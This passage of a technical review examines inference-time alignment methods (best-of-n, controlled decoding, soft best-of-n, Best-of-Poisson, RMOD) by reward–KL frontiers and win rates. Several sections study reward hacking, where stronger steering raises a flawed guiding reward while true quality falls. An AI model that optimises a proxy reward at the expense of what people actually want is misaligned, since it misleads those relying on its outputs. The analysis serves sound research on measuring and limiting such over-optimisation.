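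Normally distributed rewards show the size of the error. With a standard deviation of 1, the true frontier is a reward gain of √(2 KL), or 4.29 at 9.21 nats. The best of 10,000 samples gains only 3.85 on average, and no weighting of those samples can give a higher average. For normal rewards, the formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues gives exactly the earlier rule that reward grows with the square root of KL, although they present the formula as disproving that rule.

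The exact frontier can be computed when there are few enough outputs to enumerate. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Decision Space of Pretrained Models through Structured Re-Decoding*, calculate one for a protein-design model that fills four positions with any of 20 amino acids. Of the 160,000 combinations, 27,648 meet their constraints. They compare policies that can return only sequences from a fixed pool of samples. If the pool holds a share m of the reference probability, every such policy has a KL of at least −log m. Pools from 64 draws held 14.7% on average, and a policy limited to a pool with that share has a KL of at least 1.92 nats even before any steering.

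For long text, a stored pool of candidates holds almost none of the base model's probability, so a decoder that reuses one pool for every request has a very large KL divergence from the base model. The usual best-of-n curves don't apply to this decoder because they assume it samples new candidates for each request.

### Controlled Decoding's experiments

In 2024, Mudgal and colleagues published the best-known curves for guided decoding. They steered PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, with a value network fine-tuned from the same model. They trained one version of the network, CD-FUDGE, to predict the final reward of sampled responses, and another, CD-Q, to match its own average prediction one token later.

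Mudgal and colleagues used three rewards. The first was the logarithm of response length, which they chose because it is noise-free and leaves no flawed reward model to exploit. The second was the log-probability that a classifier gives to a reply being helpful and harmless, and the third was a learned score for summary quality. The baselines were best-of-K (best-of-n with n = K) and three training methods: PPO, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and IPO, a variant of DPO with extra regularization. They generated fresh pairs from the policy during DPO and IPO training, and ran each training method several times to cover a range of KLs.

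When the reward was response length, best-of-K and blockwise decoding with CD-Q had the best curves. Blockwise decoding with K = 6 reached about the same length and KL as best-of-50, with roughly an eighth of the candidates. The formula gives 2.93 nats for best-of-50 and 0.96 nats for each six-candidate block, so equal KLs imply about three blocks per response. Token reweighting came next, ahead of the training methods. Blockwise decoding did much worse with CD-FUDGE than with CD-Q. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noise is the cause, because CD-FUDGE's length predictions for finished responses were far more scattered than CD-Q's.

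When the same CD-Q network steered PaLM 2-S, a larger model it had not been trained with, blockwise decoding still matched best-of-K on length. Mudgal and colleagues also compared methods using the same number of parallel candidates (K = 4, 8 or 16). Blockwise decoding from the original model produced better length–KL curves than best-of-K from a DPO-trained model, and its lead grew with K.

The plots for the other two rewards have a judged win rate on the vertical axis, so they are not reward–KL curves. In those plots, blockwise decoding beat the training methods but did not match best-of-K. Larger blocks generally gave better trade-offs on the helpful-and-harmless task, up to the largest size tested, 32 tokens.

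Mudgal and colleagues estimated the KL from log-probabilities for token reweighting and the trained policies, but plotted upper bounds for best-of-K and blockwise decoding. An upper bound puts a point too far to the right, so exact KLs would only increase blockwise decoding's lead over the trained policies. Comparisons between block sizes are less reliable, because halving the block length doubles the bound regardless of the true KL.

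The bound can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose the reference model writes 32 random bits and the reward is the number of ones. Blockwise decoding with one-bit blocks, two candidates and exact values makes each bit a 1 with probability 0.75. The resulting distribution is exactly the target for β = 0.91. To get the same average of 24 ones, best-of-n on whole strings needs n = 311.

| Decoder | Average number of ones | Upper bound on KL | True KL |
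|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 for each bit | 24 | 6.18 | 4.19 |
| Best of 311 whole strings | 24 | 4.74 | 4.66 |

The bounds make the decoder with short blocks look 1.4 nats worse than the other, even though only the short-block decoder is optimal. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses a similar reward, summed over independent symbols, and also finds that best-of-n is inefficient on long blocks. Real value networks are less accurate on short prefixes, so longer blocks may still have been better in Mudgal and colleagues' experiment. The plotted bounds can't show whether longer blocks were better or only looked better because KL was bounded rather than measured.

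Another plot reports a total KL of about 5 nats for DPO combined with blockwise decoding, obtained by adding 2.5 for the DPO model and 2.5 for the decoding. This sum understates the KL because the steered decoder favours responses that DPO had already made more likely, so the DPO step contributes more than 2.5 nats. In the four-response example, the target for β = 1 is 0.222 nats from the reference, and the target for β = 0.5 is 0.134 nats from the target for β = 1. These add up to 0.356, but the target for β = 0.5 is 0.656 nats from the reference. The combined method's small apparent advantage on that plot may therefore come from the understated KL.

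### Best-of-n against an estimated frontier

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n and two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, with one another and with an estimated frontier. GRPO scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They steered Zephyr-7B towards safe answers on BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful ones, and Pythia-1B towards better summaries of Reddit posts. To estimate the frontier, they drew 10,000 responses per prompt from the reference model. They ran best-of-n with n up to 10,000 and estimated its KL with Beirami and colleagues' estimator.

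Best-of-n was on or near the estimated frontier throughout, while PPO and GRPO were well below it. On the safety task, the highest reward gain in the plotted range was 2.764 for the frontier and 2.722 for best-of-n. The best runs in large hyperparameter sweeps reached 2.117 for GRPO and 2.084 for PPO. On summaries, the frontier reached 0.387 and best-of-n 0.385.

Those maxima agree almost automatically. The safety frontier ends at 9.14 nats, just short of log 10,000. At that point, nearly all the weight for each prompt is on its highest-scoring sample, so the estimated optimum is practically the reward of best-of-10,000. The middle of the curve gives better evidence for best-of-n, because 10,000 samples are more than enough to estimate the optimum there.

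It is more certain that PPO and GRPO fall short of the optimum, because the estimated frontier tends to be lower than the true one. Beating them is therefore weak evidence that a decoder is close to optimal. A decoder with a gain of 2.3 on the safety task would beat every PPO and GRPO run and still fall a sixth short of the highest estimated gain. In Mudgal and colleagues' curves, blockwise decoding beats PPO, DPO and IPO on length, but the curves don't include a frontier, so they don't show how much more reward was attainable.

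A policy whose point looks close to the frontier can still be some distance from every target. The comparison below of best-of-n with the exact frontier assumes that rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and that no two responses tie.

| n | KL | Reward gain of best-of-n | Frontier gain at that KL | Share of frontier gain | Nats to nearest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
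| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 91% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 92% | 0.22 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 93% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 | 95% | 0.79 |

As n grows, best-of-n gets a larger share of the attainable reward but moves further from the nearest target. The standard deviation of rewards is always 1 under the target, but under best-of-n it falls to about 0.3 at n = 10,000.

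Some recent comparisons report a KL that readers cannot use in this way. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) plots curves for several training methods and concludes that its own method, DAR, dominates. But DAR's horizontal axis shows the divergence from a mixture of the original model and the current policy. Because the mixture includes the current policy, this divergence will usually be smaller than the KL from the original model, which shifts DAR's curve to the left.

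Some papers don't report KL. For example, *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes the reward–KL trade-off as the motivation for best-of-n and related methods, but evaluates its decoder by accuracy on visual questions and school mathematics. Accuracy is useful in practice, but it doesn't measure how close a decoder is to the reward–KL frontier.

### Averages over prompts

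Published curves plot reward and KL averaged over many prompts. Using the same β on every prompt gives the best average reward for a given average KL. The resulting target policy has a higher KL on prompts where responses differ a lot in reward, and a low KL where their rewards are nearly equal. Best-of-n with a fixed n has about the same KL on every prompt, as long as repeated responses and tied rewards are rare.

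Suppose one prompt has the four responses of the running example, and a second has the same responses with rewards a tenth as large. At β = 1, the target has a KL of 0.222 nats on the first prompt and 0.002 on the second, an average of 0.112. Its average reward gain is 0.234. A policy that is on the frontier for both prompts but has a KL of 0.112 nats on each gains only 0.182 on average. This is 22% less than the gain attainable at the same average KL, and the entire loss comes from dividing the KL equally between the prompts.

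A decoder below the averaged frontier may therefore still be perfectly efficient on each prompt. The averaged curve doesn't show whether this is the case or whether the decoder samples poorly within prompts, which needs a different remedy. Plotting each prompt separately would show the difference, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues' estimator already produces a frontier for each prompt.

### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

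Best-of-n can also fall well short of the frontier on a single prompt. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three possible responses, whose reference probabilities are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-5 has a KL of 0.60 nats and an expected reward of 0.277, while the frontier at that KL is 0.373. Best-of-5 falls short because it often returns the middle response, which it picks whenever the candidates include that response but not the best one. The target puts more probability on the best response and limits its KL by also leaving more on the worst. By n = 50, best-of-n nearly always finds the best response, and its expected reward is 0.770 against a frontier of 0.778.

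Soft best-of-n can stay close to the frontier in this example because it has two settings, n and β. With five candidates, though, its reward cannot exceed 0.277, the reward of best-of-5. By the paper's worst-case bound, 50 candidates guarantee a forward KL of at most 0.1 nats if β is at least 0.33. In the three-response example, this guarantee covers the frontier only up to a reward of about 0.33, less than half the reward of best-of-50.

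A second theorem shows that, for non-negative rewards, the expected reward of soft best-of-n is lower than the target's by at most a fraction M/(M + n), where M is exp(r_max/β)/Z − 1 and r_max is the highest reward. In the four-response example at β = 1 and n = 2, the bound is 36% and the actual shortfall is 17%. Most of this shortfall comes from steering too weakly, since soft best-of-2 is almost on the frontier.

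Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, get close to the frontier with a single setting. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference model, the reward u of the returned response has density

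(μu + 1) exp(μ(u − 1))

The target's density is exponential in u. Best-of-Poisson's density is an exponential times a slowly changing factor, while best-of-n's is a power of u. Best-of-Poisson's average reward is 1 − 1/μ + (1 − exp(−μ))/μ², and Khalaf and colleagues also derive an exact formula for its KL.

The reported KL of Best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the target with the same expected reward, for any μ. Evaluating the underlying formulas directly gives a smaller maximum of about 0.0007 nats, for μ between 3 and 4. Because the rewards match, this difference is also the reverse KL between Best-of-Poisson and that target. For ordinary best-of-n on uniform rewards, the largest difference is 0.023 nats, at n = 3, so using a random number of candidates removes nearly all of an already small error.

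The result depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are uniformly distributed. Khalaf and colleagues argue that this assumption loses little generality, because each reward can be replaced by its percentile among reference responses. This preserves the ranking, so the output of best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson stays the same, but the target changes. A response at the 99.9th percentile may have a far higher reward than one at the 99th, and percentiles don't capture the size of that gap. With normally distributed rewards and large μ, Best-of-Poisson behaves almost exactly like best-of-n, so at 10,000 candidates it too is about 0.8 nats from the nearest target for the original reward. The near-optimality result applies to the average percentile, which is the chance that a response outscores a random one from the reference model.

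### Different decoders at the same point

Two decoders with the same reward and KL have the same score J at every β, so they are equally far from every target in reverse KL, but they can still be far from each other. In the four-response example, one decoder could return 01 or 10, and another 01 or 11, each with equal probability. Both have a reward of 1.5 and a KL of 0.693 nats, and both are 0.432 nats from the nearest target, but 01 is the only response they share. This cannot happen on the frontier, where a single prompt has only one policy at each KL below the maximum.

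In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1B with PPO and with their own algorithm, on Reddit summaries and on dialogue. The two reward–KL curves nearly coincided, but a language model acting as judge consistently preferred the new algorithm's responses, so the policies must have differed in ways that reward and KL did not capture.

A curve also depends on which reward is on the vertical axis. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, the expected true reward either changes in one direction as steering gets stronger or has a single turning point. Often it rises and then falls, while the reward that guides the decoder keeps rising. They demonstrate this with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, using small reward models to guide decoding and a larger one as the true reward. In a separate test, the guiding reward had artificial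 errors only on the top 5% of responses. From about 50 candidates, soft best-of-n with a tuned β achieved around 10% more true reward than best-of-n. Best-of-n would still have looked like the stronger optimizer on a plot of the guiding reward.

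## Win rates against best-of-n and RLHF-trained models

Many evaluations of guided decoding report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a decoder's response beats another model's response to the same prompt. The usual opponent is the reference model. For one prompt, Beirami and colleagues define the win rate as

W = P(r(y) > r(z)) + ½ P(r(y) = r(z))

where y comes from the decoder and z from the reference model. Ties count half, so the reference model scores 50% against itself.

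Other papers treat ties differently. Mudgal and colleagues count only strictly higher rewards as wins, while a win-or-tie rate counts every tie as a full win. In the four-response example, two reference responses have equal rewards 37.5% of the time, so the reference model would score 31% against itself on strict wins and 69% on win-or-tie. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* reports an average win-or-tie rate of about 67% for decoders using its reshaped reward against the same decoders using the original one. GPT-4 graded the responses from 1 to 10, which allows ties. If a third of the comparisons were ties, two equally good decoders would also score 67%.

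### Who picks the winner

The winner can be the response that scores higher under the guiding reward. This win rate measures how strongly the decoder optimizes that reward, but does not measure the reward's quality. Scoring with a separate reward model shows whether the gains carry over to a scorer that the decoder never used. Published comparisons most often use a person or a large language model to read both responses and pick the better one.

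A judged win rate depends both on how well the decoder follows its reward and on how well the reward matches the judge's preferences. A decoder that sampled exactly from the target could still lose to the reference model if the reward were bad enough. A large difference in reward may also leave the judge's verdict unchanged. In a test with Zephyr-7B, *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) used a harmlessness reward that ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 rated over 90% of the responses above −12 as harmless, so raising the reward further could increase that share only slightly.

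Judges also make random errors, which pull win rates towards 50%. If a judge reversed a quarter of its verdicts at random, a true win rate of 91% would appear as 70.5%, and one of 95% as 72.5%. Small samples add noise too. With 300 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points.

### Why best-of-n is the yardstick

Best-of-n is simple and has a predictable win rate against the reference model. If we draw n + 1 responses from the reference model and assign n to best-of-n and one to its opponent, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1) when there are no ties. Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound even when ties are possible. If different responses never tie, the win rate is below this bound by at most (n − 1)/2 times the probability that two reference responses are identical.

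The bound applies only when the guiding reward determines the winner, and ties can keep the win rate well below it. Suppose the reference model solves a mathematics problem half the time. A decoder that always solves it ties with every correct reference answer, so its win rate is 75% if each tie counts as half a win.

Best-of-n is also close to the highest win rate possible at its KL divergence from the reference model. Beirami and colleagues credit this result to Gui and colleagues (2024), who studied the limit in which every individual response is very unlikely. In that limit, the figures are:

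| n | KL from reference | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest win rate at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.67% | 67.59% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.00% | 80.40% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 90.91% | 90.95% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.01% | 99.01% |

A guided decoder cannot beat best-of-n by one percentage point or more at equal KL if the guiding reward also determines the winner, and if both ties and repeated responses are rare. A larger lead in a published plot must come from a different judge, an inaccurate KL value or sampling error.

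Matching decoders on computation instead of KL can reverse their ranking. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a decoder that draws responses until one reaches a reward threshold. If a tenth of reference responses reach it, this decoder needs ten draws on average and wins 95% of comparisons against the reference model, while best-of-10 wins 90.9%. But the threshold decoder's KL is 2.30 nats, compared with 1.40 for best-of-10. At 2.30 nats, best-of-n can use 26 candidates and wins 96.3%.

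Win rates over the reference model also become less informative as they approach 100%. Best-of-16 scores 94.1% and best-of-32 scores 97.0%, but in a direct comparison best-of-32 beats best-of-16 two thirds of the time.

### A different reward has a different target

When responses are compared by the guiding reward, the win rate depends only on how they rank. Beirami and colleagues define a response's calibrated reward as the probability that a reference response scores lower, plus half the probability that the two tie. This is the response's percentile among reference responses, and a policy's win rate against the reference model is the average percentile of its responses. The policy with the highest win rate at a given KL is therefore proportional to π_ref exp(percentile/β), which is the target distribution for the percentile rather than the raw reward.

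In the four-response example, the percentiles are 0.125 for 00, 0.5 for 10 and 11, and 0.875 for 01. These are a linear function of the rewards (0, 1 and 2), so the two families of targets coincide. If the reward of 01 rises from 2 to 4, the ranking does not change, so best-of-2 produces the same outputs. But the target at β = 1 now returns 01 in 89% of cases instead of 53%. The divergence of best-of-2 from the target therefore grows from 0.023 to 0.633 nats, while its win rate stays at 64.1%.

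The same happens when there are many possible responses. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-10,000 is 0.79 nats from the nearest raw-reward target, as the comparison with the exact frontier showed, but its win rate of 99.99% is almost the highest possible at its KL. Matching best-of-n on win rate is therefore no evidence that a method is close to the raw-reward target.

Even for the percentile reward, policies with similar win rates can differ noticeably. Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, with reference probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 in order of increasing reward. Best-of-5 has a win rate of 74.2%, and the optimal policy at the same KL has 74.8%. But the optimal policy returns the worst response 2.9% of the time, compared with 0.2% for best-of-5.

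There is one case in which a win rate does measure closeness. If the designer deliberately takes the percentile as the reward and ties are negligible, the percentile is uniformly distributed under the reference model, and the partition function is known:

Z = β (exp(1/β) − 1)

The gap identity then gives the decoder's reverse KL from the target as log Z − W/β + KL(π, π_ref), without samples from the target. For best-of-4 at β = 0.2, this is 3.384 − 4 + 0.636 = 0.020 nats. The formula requires a win rate measured with the guiding reward and an accurate KL, so it does not work with a judge's win rate or a loose upper bound on KL.

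### Controlled Decoding before a judge

Mudgal and colleagues used a larger model, PaLM 2-L, to compare responses from PaLM 2-XXS with and without steering. Blockwise decoding beat the trained models but did not match best-of-K. This held on helpfulness and harmlessness with either value network, and on Reddit summaries, where IPO was the only trained model compared. Token reweighting improved little on the trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They report these results only as curves of win rate against KL, without exact margins.

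In principle, the curves compare methods at equal KL, but the plotted KLs for best-of-K and blockwise decoding are again upper bounds. The bound is looser for blockwise decoding, which may explain part of its apparent disadvantage. The methods also use different amounts of computation. A trained policy generates one response, while best-of-K generates K candidate responses and blockwise decoding generates K candidates for each block, and K varies along their curves.

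Best-of-K also had a more accurate scorer, because it ranked complete responses with the reward model itself. The reward model matched human preferences on 70.9% of test pairs, while the value networks matched them on only about 63%, even when scoring complete responses. A perfect value network would equal the reward model on complete responses, so the gap of about eight points comes from errors in learning. Best-of-K's lead may therefore be due as much to the quality of the value networks as to the decoding rule.

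Blockwise decoding performed about as well as best-of-K in two judged tests. In the first, Mudgal and colleagues used the value network trained with PaLM 2-XXS to steer a different model, PaLM 2-XS, and found the two methods on a par for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the second, they started from a DPO-trained model and this time gave both methods the same number of parallel candidates, four. The judged win rates were again about equal.

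Training the model first also reduced the number of candidates that guided decoding needed. The DPO model with eight candidates per block gave about the same trade-off as the original model with 32. Excluding the compute used for training, combining the two methods can therefore take less compute than guided decoding alone.

### RMOD against DPO and GRPO

Son and colleagues compared RMOD, their blockwise decoder for several objectives, with models trained by DPO and GRPO. All methods started from the 2-billion-parameter model gemma-2-2b-it. GPT-4o assessed harmlessness and helpfulness separately, and the win rate compares the worse of a response's two results with the worse of the reference response's two. The blockwise decoders used 16 candidates per 16-token block.

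| Method | Worst-case win rate | KL from reference (nats) | Seconds per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% | at most 27.73 | 3.28 |
| Model trained on RMOD's responses | 57.9% | 8.48 | 0.32 |
| Blockwise decoding, equal weights | 57.6% | at most 28.14 | 3.14 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 54.6% | 336.08 | 0.32 |
| DPO, equal weights | 52.8% | 0.5 | 0.32 |

RMOD has the highest win rate, but the methods differ in both KL and computation. Their measured KLs range from 0.5 to 336 nats, and blockwise decoding takes about ten times as long per token as sampling from the trained models. The DPO model barely moved from the reference, so its low score may only be due to weak training. The GRPO model moved too far, and a run with a stronger KL penalty might have done better.

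The measure also favours RMOD because RMOD optimizes the worse of the two objectives, while the trained models optimize their average. Blockwise decoding with equal weights is a fairer comparison for GRPO, and it leads GRPO by three points. Even if GPT-4o judged all 1,024 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so sampling error could explain that lead. It could also explain RMOD's 1.5-point lead over blockwise decoding with equal weights, a comparison in which both methods used the same number of candidates and the same block length.

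Son and colleagues also calculated win rates using the rewards that guided decoding. These win rates fell for every decoder as the block length increased from 16 to 256 tokens. Responses have at most 256 tokens, so decoding with the longest block means choosing among complete responses, as best-of-n does. Shorter blocks also allow a much higher KL. With 16 candidates, the upper bound on KL is 27.73 nats for 16-token blocks and 1.84 nats for a single 256-token block. The higher win rates of shorter blocks could therefore come from stronger steering rather than a better approximation of the target.

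None of the judged win rates is high for the policy's KL divergence from the reference. If a judge ranked responses by a fixed score with few ties, a policy optimal for that score could win 59% of comparisons with the reference at a divergence of only 0.05 nats. The trained models and decoders instead optimize reward-model scores, and GPT-4o's judgments evidently don't always agree with those scores.

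Other recent papers report large gains over competing decoders in judged comparisons, but these results do not establish how guided decoding compares with training. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* reports a GPT-4 win-or-tie rate for helpfulness 22.3% above that of an earlier multi-objective decoder, while keeping harmlessness above a threshold. *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder that switches between several tuned models token by token, and reports a win-or-tie rate of 71.89% against the best previous decoding method. Because others had already trained those models, the result reflects training as well as decoding.

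### More reward and fewer wins

Stronger guidance can raise the reward while making the responses worse. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* shows this with ARGS, which applies a reward model to unfinished text during decoding. The experiment used Qwen3-8B, greedy decoding and prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward strength 1/β ranged from 0.5 to 2, and GPT-4 compared 300 responses at each setting with those of the unsteered model.

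As the guidance strength increased above 0.5, the average reward rose but the win-or-tie rate fell below 40%. Since ties count as wins, the unsteered model won outright in more than 60% of comparisons. The paper calls this reward hacking, and reserves the term over-steering for guidance so strong that the reward itself falls. There was no sign of reward hacking at a strength of 0.5.

Limiting each token's reward to at most 5 or 2 lowered the average reward but raised the win-or-tie rate at the higher strengths. With the limit of 2, there was no reward hacking at any strength tested. The limit may help simply by weakening the steering. The unsteered model's complete responses averaged 2.76 on the same kind of prompts, so if unfinished responses score similarly, a limit of 2 would give many candidates the same reward, and the choice between them would depend on the language model's probabilities.

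The experiment does not show whether the target distribution would also have lost to the unsteered model. Greedy ARGS approximates the target poorly because it uses scores for unfinished text and always takes the top-scoring token. Either the decoding rule or the reward model could have caused the decline. KL would help to distinguish these causes, but the plot shows reward and win-or-tie rate without it.

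An imperfect reward is enough to cause such a decline. Suppose that 1% of the reference model's responses have a flaw that makes them worse than all others, but the reward model gives them the highest scores. It ranks all other pairs correctly, so it disagrees with the true ranking on only 2% of pairs. Best-of-n then has these win rates:

| n | Win rate by guiding reward | Win rate by true reward |
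|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 82.3% |
| 30 | 96.8% | 71.7% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 36.6% |

Flawed responses rarely appear among the candidates at small n, but by n = 100 at least one appears 63% of the time, and best-of-n returns it. The target policy for the guiding reward would also concentrate on these responses as β shrinks. Under strong steering, a decoder close to the target would therefore have a very low true win rate, while one that approximated the target badly could do much better.

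### The dispute over best-of-n

When the reward is imperfect, the value of best-of-n as a yardstick depends partly on how one measures success. Huang and colleagues (2025) measured it by expected true reward. They proved that if the learned reward has a small mean squared error on the reference model's responses, best-of-n is still suboptimal in general, even with the best choice of n. Their alternative penalizes the chi-square divergence from the reference instead of KL. Its weights grow linearly with the reward rather than exponentially, so extreme scores have less influence.

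Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that win rate is often the more natural goal. Reward models usually learn from pairwise comparisons, and nobody observes a true numerical reward. Doubling a learned reward leaves the output of best-of-n unchanged but can greatly change the squared error. They note that in the 2025 experiments of Huang and colleagues, who included Block, well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the cautious method or needed fewer samples.

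Their analysis measures reward error by ε, the probability that the learned and true rewards disagree about a pair of reference responses, with half weight if only one of them has a tie. It compares best-of-n with any chosen policy, called the comparator. Up to a constant, best-of-n's true win rate falls short of the comparator's by at most

n ε log(1/ε) + E_M, where M = n/log(1/ε)

E_M is the total, over all responses, of the comparator's probability in excess of M times the reference probability. It shrinks as n grows, because more candidates make it easier to find a response the comparator would return. The first term grows with n, because best-of-n can return a response up to n times as often as the reference model does, and this can magnify reward errors by up to the same factor. Sriraman and Block prove that no method limited to drawing and scoring responses from the reference model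 can improve on the best balance between these terms by more than a logarithmic factor.

This result shows how performance changes with n and ε, but it gives no useful guarantee for a typical reward model. Mudgal and colleagues' reward model ranked 29% of test pairs differently from the human labels. That figure may differ from ε, because some of the disagreement is noise in the labels and the pairs were not sampled from the reference model. If ε were 0.29, the term nε alone would exceed 1 at n = 4, and 1 is the largest possible shortfall in win rate.

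The two sides mainly disagree about rare, extreme outcomes. In the example with flawed responses, the true win rate of best-of-100 is 36.6% whether the flawed responses are slightly worse than the rest or catastrophic, while expected reward depends heavily on how bad they are. Win rate may be a reasonable goal for style or general helpfulness, but it is a poor one where a few responses could do serious harm.

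Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-n becomes vulnerable to reward hacking at large n, and they propose a variant that does not get worse with more samples. It draws N responses and returns one at random from the top N/M, where M is fixed in advance. As N grows, its output distribution approaches the reference model restricted to the top 1/M of responses, which is the distribution the threshold decoder samples from. The variant still requires a good choice of M. In the example with flawed responses, M = 10 gives a true win rate of 86% for large N, which is higher than best-of-n reaches at any n, but M = 100 gives 0.5% because the flawed responses make up the entire top 1%.

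In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue that the better strategy differs by prompt. If high-scoring responses are rare, aggressive selection helps find them. If many responses score near the maximum, they recommend the cautious linear weights, because reward errors are then more likely to cause a bad selection. Their method uses the top-scoring samples to estimate which case applies and interpolates between exponential and linear weights.

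The tests used up to 1,024 candidates. An answer checker supplied the true reward on mathematics and multiple-choice problems, and a separate reward model supplied it on open-ended instructions. Best-of-n's true reward rose at first, then fell while its guiding reward kept rising. The cautious method avoided the fall but stopped improving early, and the adaptive method reached higher true rewards than the cautious one. When answers are either right or wrong, a one-point change in accuracy changes the win rate by half a point, so best-of-n's win rate also declines late on these problems. This decline is consistent with Sriraman and Block's optimality result, which applies only to a well-chosen n.

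None of these results shows that a decoder is close to the KL-regularized target. Linear weights and most settings of the adaptive method converge to other distributions by design. The argument for using win rate also weakens the argument for the raw-reward target, because that target changes whenever the reward is rescaled at fixed β. The scale is meaningful if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, since a reward difference of 1 then means that people prefer the higher-reward response 73% of the time.

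### What a win-rate study has to report

To show how close a decoder is to the optimal policy, a study needs to report the average guiding reward, the KL from the reference model and β alongside the win rate. Readers can then calculate J for each decoder and rank the decoders by closeness. A judged win rate cannot replace the reward in that calculation. Best-of-n and blockwise decoding have no β of their own, so a study that includes them has to use the same β for every method. It also has to state whether each KL is an estimate or an upper bound.

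Comparisons of computation should include both the number of candidates and the time taken, because methods with equal candidate counts can differ greatly in speed. In Son and colleagues' tests, best-of-16 took 1.0 second per 100 tokens, while blockwise decoding with 16 candidates took 3.14 seconds. Comparisons should also include the computation used to train a value network or policy, divided by the number of responses it will help generate.

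Readers need to know the judge's model and prompt, the number of comparisons, how ties were handled, and whether the order of the two responses was randomized. Reporting the win rate under the guiding reward alongside the judge's win rate would help locate the cause of a failure. If both are low, the decoder is probably optimizing its reward poorly. If only the judge's win rate is low, the reward is more likely the cause.

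A decoder may win partly because its responses are longer. When Mudgal and colleagues selected blocks for helpfulness and harmlessness alone, responses became longer. Adding a length penalty kept responses close to their original length but lowered the judged win rate. The longer responses may have been more useful, or PaLM 2-L may have rated longer responses higher regardless of quality. Comparing responses of similar length would help distinguish these explanations.
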